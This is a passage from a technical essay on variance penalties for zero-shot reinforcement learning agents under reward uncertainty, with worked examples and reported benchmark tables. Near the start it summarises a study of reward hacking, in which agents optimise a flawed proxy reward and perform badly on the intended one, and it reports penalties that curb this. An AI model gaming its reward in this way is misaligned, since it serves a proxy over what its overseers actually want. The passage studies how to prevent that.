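The variance on the right is taken over states and measures how unevenly the density is spread across them. It is zero only if $d=1$ everywhere, meaning the policy visits states exactly as often as they appear in the data. The simplified penalty thus pulls the agent towards the data distribution. Whether this is desirable depends on who collected the data. When the reward is uncertain, the agent falls back on the behaviour in the recordings, which is useful if they come from a competent operator but not if they come from random actions.

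If an agent has enough features to identify every reward exactly, the conditional variance is zero, but the simplified penalty still discourages it from going to the best state and staying there.

Spatial variance has another name in statistics, the chi-squared divergence of the policy's occupancy measure from the data distribution. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used this divergence against reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a flawed stand-in for the intended reward and badly on the intended reward itself. They trained agents on the flawed reward with a penalty on the square root of the divergence from a "base policy", an existing policy that behaves sensibly. They compared it with the more common penalty on differences in the choice of actions. The table gives median scores on the intended reward over five training runs, with chi-squared penalties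 throughout:

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −2.18 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −10.68 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −54.7 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.07 |

Without a penalty, every agent performed far worse than its base policy. Penalizing the states visited prevented this in all four environments, and agents trained this way clearly beat the base policy in three. In traffic control, the improvement was within the variation between runs, although a version of the penalty that counted states and actions together reached −1.15.

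Comparing states instead of actions can matter because small changes in actions can add up. For example, an agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step barely changes its actions, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the states visited captures this drift.

This evidence comes from a related method, because Laidlaw and colleagues trained one agent on one wrong reward rather than a family of policies on a prior over rewards. They also report results for each penalty at the strength that gave the highest intended reward. A designer who cannot observe the intended reward could not choose the strength that way.

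### An unknown goal

Variance matters most when policies have the same expected return. This happens when the reward comes from the goal-reaching prior and the embedding contains no information about the goal $s^*$. A policy's return is then $d(s^*)/(1-\gamma)$, and because $d$ averages 1, every fixed policy has expected return $1/(1-\gamma)$. The variance of the return is $\mathrm{Var}_\rho(d)/(1-\gamma)^2$, so the variance penalty alone determines which policy is best, and it favours even coverage.

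In the corridor, the policy that walks right returns 0, 0, 5, 4.5 or 40.5, depending on which of the five states is the goal. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 15.4. Another policy has an expected return of 10 for every goal, because it spends a fifth of its discounted time in each state. In state 3 it steps left or right with probability 2/9 each, and otherwise stays. In states 2 and 4 it steps towards the nearer end with probability 1/9, and otherwise stays. Once it reaches an end, it remains there.

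"Even" here means in proportion to the data, but that meaning depends on how the prior scales the rewards. If the goal is in place A with probability 80% and in place B with probability 20%, scaling by $1/\rho$ makes the risk-free policy spend 80% of its time in A. If each goal is instead worth 1, the expected return is the same for both goals only when the policy splits its time equally. Its average reward per step is then 0.5, compared with 0.8 for always staying in A. The square-root rule for repeated attempts, which Eysenbach and Levine also proved for unknown goal states, minimises a different quantity from either of these and puts 67% on A.

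Singh, Saket and Raghuveer (2025), in *Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at a similar penalty without any uncertainty about the reward. Their agent earns 1 in each of several goal states and should visit all of them, because a robot that relies on one goal fails if that goal becomes unavailable. With $\mu(s)$ for the occupancy measure of state $s$, they maximise

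$$\sum_{s\in\text{goals}}\Big(\mu(s)-\tfrac12\mu(s)^2\Big).$$

If an agent believes that each of three goals is worth 1 on average, with independent errors of variance 1, its score can be calculated as the mean minus half the variance. It scores 0.5 if it always uses the same goal and 0.83 if it divides its time equally between the three.

### Three places

When average rewards differ, the penalty has to trade them against risk. Suppose an agent can divide its time among three places, and travel takes no time. Given $z$, their mean rewards are 1.0, 0.8 and 0, and the residual reward in each has variance 1, independently of the others. If the agent spends the shares $\mu_1,\mu_2,\mu_3$ of its time in them, its reward per step has

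$$\text{mean}=\mu_1+0.8\,\mu_2,\qquad\text{variance}=\mu_1^2+\mu_2^2+\mu_3^2 .$$

The agent maximises the mean minus $\kappa$ times the variance. The return is the reward per step divided by $1-\gamma$, so $\kappa$ corresponds to $\lambda/(1-\gamma)$ in the penalised loss. When $\gamma=0.9$, setting $\kappa=0.5$ is equivalent to setting $\lambda=0.05$.

When the agent divides its time optimally, moving a little time from one place to another cannot increase the objective. The marginal value of a place, $m_i-2\kappa\mu_i$, where $m_i$ is its mean reward, is therefore equal for all the places the agent uses, and no higher for any place it avoids. For $\kappa=0.5$, this requires $1.0-\mu_1=0.8-\mu_2$. Since the shares add up to 1, they are 0.6 and 0.4. Both places then have a marginal value of 0.4, while the third has a marginal value of 0, so the agent does not visit it.

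| $\kappa$ | Time shares | Mean | Variance | Chance of a negative reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.43, 0.38, 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 11% |
| very large | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 15% |

A moderate penalty lowers the mean by 8% and almost halves the variance. The agent starts to use the second place at $\kappa=0.1$ and the third at $\kappa=0.9$. The third place has an expected reward of zero, so the agent spends time there only to reduce the variance. The last column assumes normally distributed residuals and treats the reward per step as its average over the agent's time. It shows that a larger penalty does not always make a loss less likely, because the mean eventually falls faster than the standard deviation.

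Spreading out helps little if the places' residuals are strongly correlated. If the residuals of the first two places have a correlation of 0.9, the shares for $\kappa=2$ change to about 0.56, 0.06 and 0.37. The second place adds almost no protection, so the agent prefers the third place to the second, even though the third has a mean of 0. Under the smooth Dirichlet prior, an agent would therefore have to hedge between distant states.

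Investors use the same calculation to divide money among assets instead of time among places. But an agent that picks one fixed action in each state cannot divide its time between places where it could stay. The penalised loss is a general utility, a nonlinear function of the occupancy measure, so its best policy may have to be random. This matters for training because a standard forward-backward agent may learn only deterministic policies, as *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* shows (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026).

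### Wider features

The penalty can also reverse the ranking of features. In the example with 100 equally common states and white noise rewards, an agent with the feature that compares two states earned seven times as much as an agent with the feature that compares the two halves of the space. But the second agent expects the same reward in all 50 states of the better half, so it can spread its time over them instead of staying in one, without lowering its mean reward. This reduces the conditional variance of its reward per step from 99 to 1.

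The agent with the two-state feature can't get this protection without giving up expected reward, because it expects a positive reward in only one state. With $\kappa=0.5$, its best policy spends about 13% of its time in that state on average and spreads the rest over the 98 unmeasured states.

| Feature | Mean reward per step | Conditional variance | Mean $-\,0.5\,\times$ variance |
|---|---|---|---|
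| Compares two states | 1.09 | 1.98 | 0.10 |
| Compares two halves | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The wide feature is better for every $\kappa$ above about 0.36. For a smaller penalty the narrow feature is still better, so adding a little variance to the loss does not guarantee wide features. Ollivier does not derive the best feature for the penalised loss, and a third feature may be better than both.

### When earning more counts as worse

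Variance treats a pleasant surprise like an unpleasant one. In the penalised loss, this can lead an agent to throw away return that it could have for free. Suppose two tasks are equally likely, the embedding identifies them exactly, and the best possible returns are 1 and 2. If the agent earns 1 on the poorer task and $x$ on the richer one, its score is

$$\frac{1+x}{2}-\lambda\,\frac{(x-1)^2}{4},$$

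which is highest at $x=1+1/\lambda$, or at the maximum of 2 if $\lambda\le1$. For $\lambda=2$, the agent deliberately earns 1.5 on the task where it could earn 2. Nobody benefits, because the agent knows which task it has and the user with the poorer task still gets 1. In general, the penalised loss discourages any further improvement on a task once its expected return exceeds the overall average by more than $1/(2\lambda)$.

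Mannor and Tsitsiklis describe the same behaviour within a single task, where an agent that has received unexpectedly large rewards may seek losses to keep the variance down. In one of their examples, the first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, and the agent then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the total must have zero variance, the best policy chooses 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1. Its total is always 1, whereas always choosing 1 would give a total of 1 or 2.

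The remedy for the two tasks is to penalise conditional variance alone. Both tasks have a conditional variance of zero, so the agent earns 1 and 2 for any $\lambda$. More generally, the loss then separates into one problem for each embedding:

$$\max_{\pi_z}\;J(z,r_z)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}\big(J(z,r)\,\big|\,z\big).$$

For fixed features, the agent's performance on one task no longer affects what it should do on another. Ollivier's derivation gives the same result because the mean term is missing.

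In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020) made a similar choice for variation within one task. They split the randomness of the return into a predictable part, which comes from moving between states whose average rewards differ, and a "chaotic" part, which comes from uncertainty about the reward once the agent has chosen an action. They penalised only the chaotic part. In their toy example, an agent moves at random between two states. The best policy earns 4 in one and 10 in the other, for a mean of 7 and a variance of 9 per step. An alternative earns 4 and 8, with a mean of 6 and a variance of 4. If the whole variance is penalised, the alternative scores higher once the penalty's weight exceeds 0.2, although it earns no more in either state. The chaotic part is zero for both policies, so when only that part is penalised, the better policy scores higher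 at any weight.

The same difference appeared in a portfolio problem. As the usual mean-variance agent became more risk-averse, it invested less in both the risk-free and the risky asset. With the restricted penalty, the agent reduced only the risky investment.

Conditional variance does not remove the problem entirely. Suppose that, given $z$, one place is certain to give a reward of 1 and another gives 1 or 5 with equal probability. With $\kappa=0.5$, the agent spends half its time in the first place, although the second never gives less. In economics, Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2009), in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, call mean-variance preferences "not economically meaningful" wherever they rank a larger payoff below a smaller one, and replace them with the closest preferences that never do so. *Dynamically Optimal Portfolios for Monotone Mean-Variance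 Preferences* finds the best investments under these new preferences when asset returns are independent over time.

It is less clear whether the replacement would help a reinforcement learning agent. *Time-Inhomogeneous Volatility Aversion for Financial Applications of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried a version of it on a path-finding problem after its agents chose routes that looked irrational. At some levels of risk aversion, the agents then took a longer, safer path to the goal, but the paper concludes that removing the disincentive to large rewards was not enough.

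Under a Gaussian prior, the problem does not arise in the first place. Given $z$, the return is then normally distributed with some mean $m$ and variance $v$, and for a normal variable $X$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-e^{-aX}\big]=-\exp\!\Big(-a\big(m-\tfrac a2 v\big)\Big).$$

Maximising this exponential utility is the same as maximising $m-\tfrac a2v$, which is the penalised objective with $\lambda=a/2$. The utility $-10e^{-0.1x}$, which made the agent in the hall choose the safe room, corresponds to $\lambda=0.05$. Exponential utility always rises with the return, so a higher return never lowers a policy's rank. This argument does not apply to the place with a reward of 1 or 5, or to rewards from a goal-reaching prior, because those rewards are not Gaussian.

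### Hedging across episodes

Another objection is that a user experiences individual episodes (separate runs), not the expected return. Because the penalty applies to the expected return, a policy can reduce the penalty by tossing a coin at the start of each episode. In the hall, an agent that goes left half the time has a much steadier expected return, but no single episode yields that return. Each one still returns either 8.91 from the right room, or 36 or −18 from the left.

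| | Always left | Left half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return if the left room is good | 36 | 22.5 |
| Expected return if the left room is bad | −18 | −4.5 |
| Variance of the expected return over rewards | 729 | 182 |
| Variance of the return in a single episode | 729 | 365 |
| Chance of a return of −18 in a single episode | 50% | 25% |

For someone who runs the agent once, the variance only halves, and the worst outcome is as bad as before. The even-coverage policy in the corridor has the same weakness. Its expected return is 10 for a goal in state 1, but in half of all episodes it drifts right and earns nothing.

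An example from Mannor and Tsitsiklis shows how much a decision can depend on whether the variance includes the effect of the agent's own coin toss. One action always gives a return of 0, and another gives a return with a mean and a variance of 1. The agent wants the highest mean with a variance of at most 0.5. If the variance includes the toss, the agent may choose the risky action at most 29% of the time. If the variance is only that of the expected return over rewards, the limit is 71%. Even when the variance includes the toss, there is not always a reason to randomise. Xia (2017) proved in *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that a deterministic policy can minimise the variance when the mean discounted performance has to equal a fixed value.

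Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this gap for any objective that is a convex function of the states visited. If $F$ is such a penalty and $d_n$ is the distribution of states actually visited in $n$ episodes, Jensen's inequality gives

$$F\big(\mathbb{E}[d_n]\big)\le\mathbb{E}\big[F(d_n)\big].$$

The penalty on the average distribution therefore never exceeds the average penalty over real batches of episodes, and it is usually smaller. Mutti and colleagues proved that the loss from optimising the penalty on the average distribution instead shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of episodes in a batch. This loss may be large for a robot that trains in a simulator and then has to perform once in the real world, but it hardly matters for an agent that serves the same request thousands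 of times. Singh and colleagues accept hedging between episodes for this reason. Their agent draws one policy at random at the start of each episode and keeps it to the end, which is enough if the aim is, for example, to discover many stable molecules over many attempts.

An agent that can count steps can also hedge within an episode. In the three-place example with $\gamma=0.9$, it could spend the first nine steps in the first place and the rest in the second. Its discounted time shares would then be 0.61 and 0.39 in every episode, close to the best division for $\kappa=0.5$. A policy that sees only the current state cannot count steps. It could move from the first place to the second with a probability of 7.4% at each step, which gives average shares of 0.6 and 0.4, but it would then spend some episodes almost entirely in one place.

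## Training policies on the penalised objective

An agent that spreads its time across states can score better under the penalised loss, but adding the penalty to a training program is not enough to produce one. The penalty depends on the occupancy density, which the policy determines, so the program can estimate the density but cannot set it directly. The program must therefore apply the penalty through the reward, and the policy must be able to choose actions at random.

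### Why penalising the estimate fails

Ollivier's algorithm for the loss of Theorem 6 trains the policies $\pi_z$ on the reward $\varphi^\top z$ with any standard method. Alongside them, it trains a model $\hat d(s,z)$ of their occupancy density. One network learns the successor measure, the discounted time that the agent will spend in each state after a given state and action, and $\hat d$ averages this over starting states. The obvious place for the penalty is the loss of $\hat d$:

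$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[(\hat d(s)-d(s))^2\big]+c\,\mathrm{Var}_{s\sim\rho}\,\hat d(s),$$

where $d$ is the true density and $c$ the weight of the penalty. Because $d$ averages 1, the minimum is at

$$\hat d(s)=1+\frac{d(s)-1}{1+c}.$$

In the corridor, the policy that walks right has the density $(0,0,0.5,0.45,4.05)$. With $c=1$, the model converges to $(0.5,0.5,0.75,0.725,2.525)$. It assigns 10% of the agent's time to state 1, which the agent never enters. For a reward of 1 in state 5, it predicts a return of 5.05, although the agent earns 8.1. The agent still walks right, because nothing in the training of $\pi_z$ depends on $\hat d$. Ollivier warns that a penalty on $d$ just makes the computation of $d$ wrong.

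### A reward that falls with use

To change the agent's behaviour, the penalty has to change its reward. Take the simplified penalty on the whole density and multiply the objective for one $z$ by $1-\gamma$, which leaves the best policy the same:

$$G(d)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[d(s)\,r_z(s)\big]-\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[d(s)^2\big],\qquad \kappa=\frac{\lambda}{1-\gamma}.$$

Suppose the agent follows its current policy in most episodes and another policy, with density $d'$, in a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of them. Its density becomes $d+\varepsilon(d'-d)$, and the objective changes by

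$$\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\Big[\big(d'(s)-d(s)\big)\big(r_z(s)-2\kappa\,d(s)\big)\Big]$$

plus a term of order $\varepsilon^2$. The most useful policy to add is therefore the optimal policy for the reward

$$\tilde r(s)=r_z(s)-2\kappa\,d(s,z).$$

As long as $d$ stays fixed while the new policy trains, $\tilde r$ is an ordinary reward function that any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise. The factor of 2 comes from differentiating the square, so the return under $\tilde r$ gives the direction in which the objective improves but not its value.

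For $z=0.2$, the corridor rewards are $(-0.4,-0.2,0,0.2,0.4)$. If the agent walks right and $\kappa$ is 0.05, the penalty changes them to $(-0.4,-0.2,-0.05,0.155,-0.005)$. State 4 now has the highest reward, because the agent spends so much time in state 5 that the penalty there is larger than the original reward.

To penalise the exact conditional variance under white noise, replace $d$ with $d_\perp$, the part of the density that the features cannot represent. For any other prior, the reward is

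$$\tilde r(s)=r_z(s)-2\kappa\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(r(s),R\,\big|\,z\big),$$

where $R$ is the reward per step that the current policy would earn. A state loses value if its uncertain reward tends to be low whenever the agent's other rewards are low, and gains value if the two offset each other. Ollivier does not derive this reward, but it follows from standard methods for nonlinear objectives.

### Averaging over policies

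In the three-place example, repeating this step makes the agent switch between the first two places forever if each new policy replaces the last. The mean rewards are 1.0, 0.8 and 0, and for $\kappa=0.5$ the best division of time is $(0.6,0.4,0)$. The reward $\tilde r$ in each place is then its mean reward minus the share of time the agent spends there. If the agent always stays in the first place, the rewards become $(0,0.8,0)$, so the next policy moves it to the second. Once it stays there, the rewards become $(1.0,-0.2,0)$, so the next policy moves it back. Neither policy scores above 0.5 on the penalised objective, whereas the best division scores 0.66.

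The solution is to compute the reward from the average of all policies so far:

| Policies so far | Average time shares | Resulting rewards | Next policy stays in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0.8, 0 | second place |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.3, 0 | first place |
| 3 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.33, 0.47, 0 | second place |
| 4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.3, 0 | first place |
| 5 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | either |

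The fifth average is exactly the best division. Later averages move around it in ever smaller steps, while the individual policies keep switching.

This is a version of the Frank–Wolfe method, a general way to optimise a smooth function over a convex set. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, applied it to agents that should visit all states as evenly as possible. Each round of their algorithm has four steps:

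1. Estimate how often the current mixture of policies visits each state.
2. Differentiate the objective at that point and use the result as a reward.
3. Train a new policy for this reward.
4. Add the new policy to the mixture with a small weight and scale down the others.

Their bound on the number of rounds depends on how quickly the derivative changes, not directly on the number of states. For an accuracy of 0.01 in the three-place example, the bound is about 6,900 rounds, each of which involves training a policy, although the run above is within 0.01 from the second policy onwards. Ollivier's penalty is harder to optimise when some states are rare, because white noise rewards vary more in those states. With 100 equally common states, the derivative changes 100 times as fast as in the three-place example, so the bound is at least 100 times as large.

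*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) describes such methods as a game in which one player picks the reward and the other picks a policy for it. With suitable players, the average policy after $K$ rounds is within order $1/\sqrt K$ of the best. The paper also proves that, in general, no fixed reward can replace the changing one. In the three-place example, the rewards at the best division are $(0.4,0.4,0)$, so an agent trained on these fixed rewards would earn just as much by staying in the first place for ever.

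A program need not fully train each policy. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) trains an online agent on a reward that changes with the average occupancy. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2022) adjusts the parameters of a single stochastic policy in small steps. In the three-place example, small enough steps from equal shares would move time towards the first two places until they had 60% and 40%.

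The Frank–Wolfe method outputs a mixture of policies. The agent draws one policy from it at the start of each episode, so it hedges only between episodes. Hazan and colleagues cite a classical result that a single policy can reproduce the occupancy measure of any mixture. In each state, this policy takes every action as often as the mixture does. Suppose the agent in the corridor walks to state 5 in half of all episodes and stops in state 4 in the other half. It spends 9% of its discounted time in state 4 in the first kind of episode and 90% in the second. Under the equivalent single policy, the agent steps right with probability $9/99$, or about 9%, each time it is in state 4.

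A zero-shot agent needs a good division of time for every $z$. Because a penalty on conditional variance gives a separate problem for each $z$, a program could run the method on all of them at once and save a copy of the policy network after each round. The saved copies would form the mixture. But this would require an accurate density model for every $z$.

### Ollivier's two proposals

Ollivier proposes two simpler ways to use the penalty. The first relies on the algorithm for Theorem 6, which also computes the features from the density, since each update raises $\varphi^\top z$ in proportion to $\hat d$. Ollivier argues that penalising the variance of $d$ in this algorithm is roughly equivalent to penalising the variance of $\varphi$. Two short calculations cast doubt on this equivalence.

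Suppose the penalty shrinks the density model to $1+(d-1)/(1+c)$, as in the corridor. In the feature update, the constant part raises $\varphi^\top z$ equally in all states. Since $z$ and $-z$ are equally likely, these changes cancel on average. The remaining update is the original divided by $1+c$, so the features change more slowly but in the same direction.

Penalising the variance of the features directly does no better under white noise. The program has to fix the scale of each feature, for instance by setting its mean square to 1. In the example with 100 states, the feature that compares two states and the one that compares two halves both average zero, so this scaling gives both a variance of exactly 1. The penalty therefore cannot favour the one that compares halves.

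Training the policies on $\tilde r$ would change their behaviour, but the features might stay narrow. With the two-state feature and $\kappa=0.5$, the penalised agent spends most of its time in the 98 states it has not measured. It visits them equally often for $z$ and $-z$, so these visits also cancel in the feature update. The feature that compares two halves of the space has a better penalised score, but alternating updates that start from the two-state feature never reach it.

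The second proposal concerns forward-backward representations. Let $\bar F(z)$ be the average of $F(s_0,a_0,z)$ over starting states and the actions that $\pi_z$ takes there. Up to a factor of $1-\gamma$, the model's estimate of the density is $\bar F(z)^\top B(s)$. Ollivier suggests adding its variance over states to the training loss (equation 67 in the paper):

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[(\bar F(z)^\top B(s))^2\big]-\big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[\bar F(z)^\top B(s)\big]\big)^2 .$$

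This term can affect behaviour, because $\pi_z$ takes the action with the largest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$, but it is less clear that the term makes the agent safer. Shrinking $F$ by the same factor for all actions leaves their ranking unchanged. If the term shrinks $F$ only for the actions that the agent currently takes, the agent may switch to others, even if their rewards are no more certain.

The term also penalises the wrong part of the density, at least under white noise. $\bar F^\top B$ is always a weighted sum of the features in $B$, so at best it equals $d_\varphi$, the part of the density that the features can represent, but the conditional variance comes entirely from $d_\perp$. Like a penalty based on the printed wording of Proposition 9, the term would discourage the agent from using the information it has. Ollivier acknowledges the underlying limitation elsewhere in the paper, where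 a density model of this form is called "too restrictive" for the algorithm of Theorem 6, so $B$ must also depend on $z$.

There appears to be no published test of either proposal. The nearest evidence comes from Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, who penalise the same variance while searching for a better embedding. They keep a trained forward-backward model fixed and start from the usual embedding of the user's reward. With $w(s)$ for the model's estimate of the density, which they force to be positive and to average 1, they adjust $z$ to maximise

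$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[w(s)\,(r(s)-\bar r)\big]-\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[(w(s)-1)^2\big]-\lambda_2\,\|z-z_{\text{start}}\|^2,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the data. (They also normalise the embeddings in the last term.) The penalty on $w$ is meant to keep the search away from behaviour that the data do not support, where its estimates are unreliable.

With settings chosen separately for each task, the search raised the average return on 16 simulated control tasks from 592.5 to 627.2. The variance penalty contributed little to this gain. Averaged over all combinations of the other settings, the return was 595.98 without the penalty, 595.74 with a penalty weight of 0.001 and 593.71 with a weight of 0.005. These tests measured the mean return for known rewards, so they cannot show whether the penalty makes returns vary less across rewards that share an embedding.

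### Soft forward-backward representations

Even with a correct objective, a standard forward-backward agent may have no suitable policy to choose. Bagatella and colleagues prove this with an environment with one state and two actions. The embedding is the pair of rewards, and $\pi_z$ takes the action with the larger one. This satisfies every condition for an exact forward-backward representation, yet no $z$ gives a policy that takes both actions. In the three-place example, a search over the policies $\pi_z$ would reach a penalised score of at most 0.5.

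Their method, Soft Forward-Backward, adds randomness during training. Besides the reward, the agent earns the entropy of its policy in each state it visits, a measure of how unpredictable its actions are. The policy is then no longer a strict maximum:

$$\pi_z(a|s)\propto\exp\big(F(s,a,z)^\top z+H(s,a,z)\big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy that the agent will collect later, which a separate network estimates. Better actions are more likely, but every action has some probability.

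This change is enough to produce any policy $\pi$ that gives every action a positive probability. If the reward for each action is $\log\pi(a|s)$, the total of reward and entropy for any policy $\pi'$ is minus the discounted sum of its Kullback–Leibler divergences from $\pi$. This total is never positive and is zero when $\pi'=\pi$, so $\pi$ is optimal. In the three-place example, rewards of $\log0.6=-0.51$ and $\log0.4=-0.92$ for choosing the first two places, and a very low reward for the third, produce almost exactly the division $(0.6,0.4,0)$.

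The match is only approximate because the best policy may never take some actions, so Bagatella and colleagues mix that policy with a little uniform randomness. If the uniform part has weight $\alpha$, the occupancy measure changes by at most $2\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ in total. For any differentiable objective and any $\epsilon>0$, a small enough $\alpha$ therefore keeps the loss below $\epsilon$, and some $z$ produces the mixed policy. The penalised objective for a given user's embedding is differentiable, so the guarantee covers it. But the guarantee assumes exact training and an embedding large enough to represent every reward (the experiments used 50 dimensions), and it does not provide a way to find the right $z$.

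The length of $z$ controls how random the policy is. In the formula above, an almost deterministic policy would need an extremely long $z$, because the reward has to outweigh the entropy. Bagatella and colleagues therefore rescale the embedding to $z'=z/(1+\|z\|)$, which always has a length below 1, and weight the entropy by $1-\|z'\|$. At length 0 the agent acts uniformly at random, and it becomes deterministic as the length approaches 1. For example, if the agent chooses once between two places whose values differ by 1 at length 1, it picks the better place 58% of the time at length 0.25, 73% at length 0.5 and almost always at length 0.9. Training covers all lengths at once, so the designer need not choose a level of randomness beforehand.

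When a user supplies an objective, the agent searches for a policy:

1. Draw 1,024 embeddings at random.
2. For each one, estimate which states its policy would visit.
3. Compute the objective from these estimates and keep the embedding with the best result.

The second step can either use $F$ and $B$ to reweight states from the dataset or use a separate flow model, a generative network trained to sample the states that a policy will visit. Unlike the Frank–Wolfe method, the search yields a single policy and requires no further training for a new objective.

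### Results in a toy environment

In the first experiments, the agent starts at the centre of a plane, jumps to a point of its choice and stays there. The task closest to Ollivier's concern, "Robust RL", uses a reward $R$ that is 1 in a region around the point $(0,0.5)$ and 0 elsewhere. The objective is the smaller of the policy's average rewards under $R$ and under $1-R$. The best policy spends half its time in the region and half outside, which gives 0.5. Bagatella and colleagues scaled the scores so that this counts as 1.

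| Task | Standard | Soft | Standard, flow model | Soft, flow model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Imitating a random expert | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Visiting states evenly | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Reaching a goal, but at most 90% of the time | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| "Robust RL" | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Average of all seven tasks | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.89 |

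The scores are averages over three training runs, and some are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is ±0.52 for the score of 0.65 and ±0.26 for the "Robust RL" score of 0.39.

On "Robust RL", better estimates helped the standard agent more than random policies did. Without a flow model, the search often picked a bad policy because the rank correlation between the agent's predicted and actual scores was only 0.19. Adding a flow model raised the correlation to 0.96. A score of 0.79 is surprisingly high for nearly deterministic policies. This may be because they still contain a little noise, so an agent that aims at the edge of the region lands inside it in some episodes and outside it in others.

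The search used both reward functions in full, with no prior and no residual reward, so it does not test Ollivier's penalty, although the two have the same solution in this case. If $R$ and $1-R$ were equally likely and the agent could not tell them apart, every policy would have a mean reward of 0.5. A policy that spends a share $p$ of its time in the region would have a variance of $(p-\tfrac12)^2$, which is also smallest at $p=\tfrac12$. To test the penalty, one would compute $r_z$ from the user's embedding, search for a second embedding whose policy has the best penalised score, and measure how much that policy's return varies across rewards that share the user's embedding.

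The agent also cannot hedge within an episode in this environment, because it stays where it first lands, either inside the region or outside it. The score of 0.96 comes entirely from randomness between episodes.

### Results on simulated robots

The second set of experiments used four domains of the DeepMind Control Suite. For ordinary rewards, Bagatella and colleagues computed the embedding in the usual way and then varied its length:

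| Length of $z$ | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniformly random) | 123 | 77 | 171 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 622 | 313 | 681 | 224 |
| 0.5 | 688 | 399 | 696 | 350 |
| 0.75 | 698 | 440 | 687 | 472 |
| 1 (least random) | 702 | 446 | 668 | 522 |

More entropy generally lowers the return, but the size of the drop varies widely. Halving the length reduces Walker's return by 2% and the maze agent's by 33%. Quadruped is an exception, with its highest return at length 0.5.

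Shortening the embedding is a poor substitute for a variance penalty because it adds randomness regardless of which rewards are uncertain. In the hall between two rooms, an agent with an entropy bonus goes to the uncertain left room about half the time, whereas one with a penalty on conditional variance and $\kappa=0.5$ would go there about 0.1% of the time. Entropy is useful for a different problem, in which an adversary chooses the rewards.

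On objectives that call for randomness, the soft agents did much better. For example, when the aim was to vary both states and actions as much as possible, Walker reached an entropy of 18.0, compared with 9.9 for the standard agent. The robust task showed no such gain. It was defined differently here, as the smaller of the robot's average speeds along two directions of movement. With flow models, the soft agent scored 0.44 on Walker against 0.51 for the standard agent, and the two were almost level on Cheetah and Quadruped. In the maze, the soft agent scored 0.52 against 0.34, but the confidence intervals overlap. Bagatella and colleagues suggest that deterministic policies may be sufficient for such tasks, and a robot can move in both directions during one episode without acting at random.

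## What protection against unfavourable rewards can be guaranteed

A variance penalty makes returns steadier, but it doesn't promise any particular return. For an agent that knows only $z$, a designer can ask for three kinds of guarantee:

- a return that the agent reaches with a chosen probability, such as 95%, if the residual reward follows the prior
- a return that the agent reaches for every reward function in a chosen set
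- a limit on the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible return, for every reward function in the set

They can call for different behaviour. In the hall between two rooms, the left room gives 4 or $-2$ per step with equal probability and the right room always gives 0.99. Ignoring the first step, the expected rewards per step are:

| Policy | If the left room is good | If the left room is bad | Largest regret |
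|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 4 | −2 | 2.99 |
| Left half the time | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Always right | 0.99 | 0.99 | 3.01 |

Going left has the highest average return. Going right has the best worst-case return and the best 95% guarantee, because the bad case is far more likely than 5%. Going left about half the time minimizes the largest regret. Minimizing average regret always gives the same policy as maximizing average return.

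For a short list of possible rewards in a small, known environment, minimising the largest regret is a linear program over occupancy measures. The problem becomes harder if the dynamics are also uncertain. *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* (Steimle et al., 2021) describes the general problem of planning for several possible models as NP-hard and notes that exact methods had been limited to small environments.

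"Robust" also has two other meanings in this field. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* concerns actions that are missing from the offline data, and *Robust Successor Features* (2026) concerns environments whose dynamics change.

### Mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation

Under a Gaussian prior, the expected return of $\pi_z$ is normally distributed once $z$ is known. For white noise, its mean is $J(z,r_z)$ and its standard deviation is $\|d_\perp\|_\rho/(1-\gamma)$, where $d_\perp$ is the part of the occupancy density that the features cannot represent. Let $q_\varepsilon$ be the number that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$. Then

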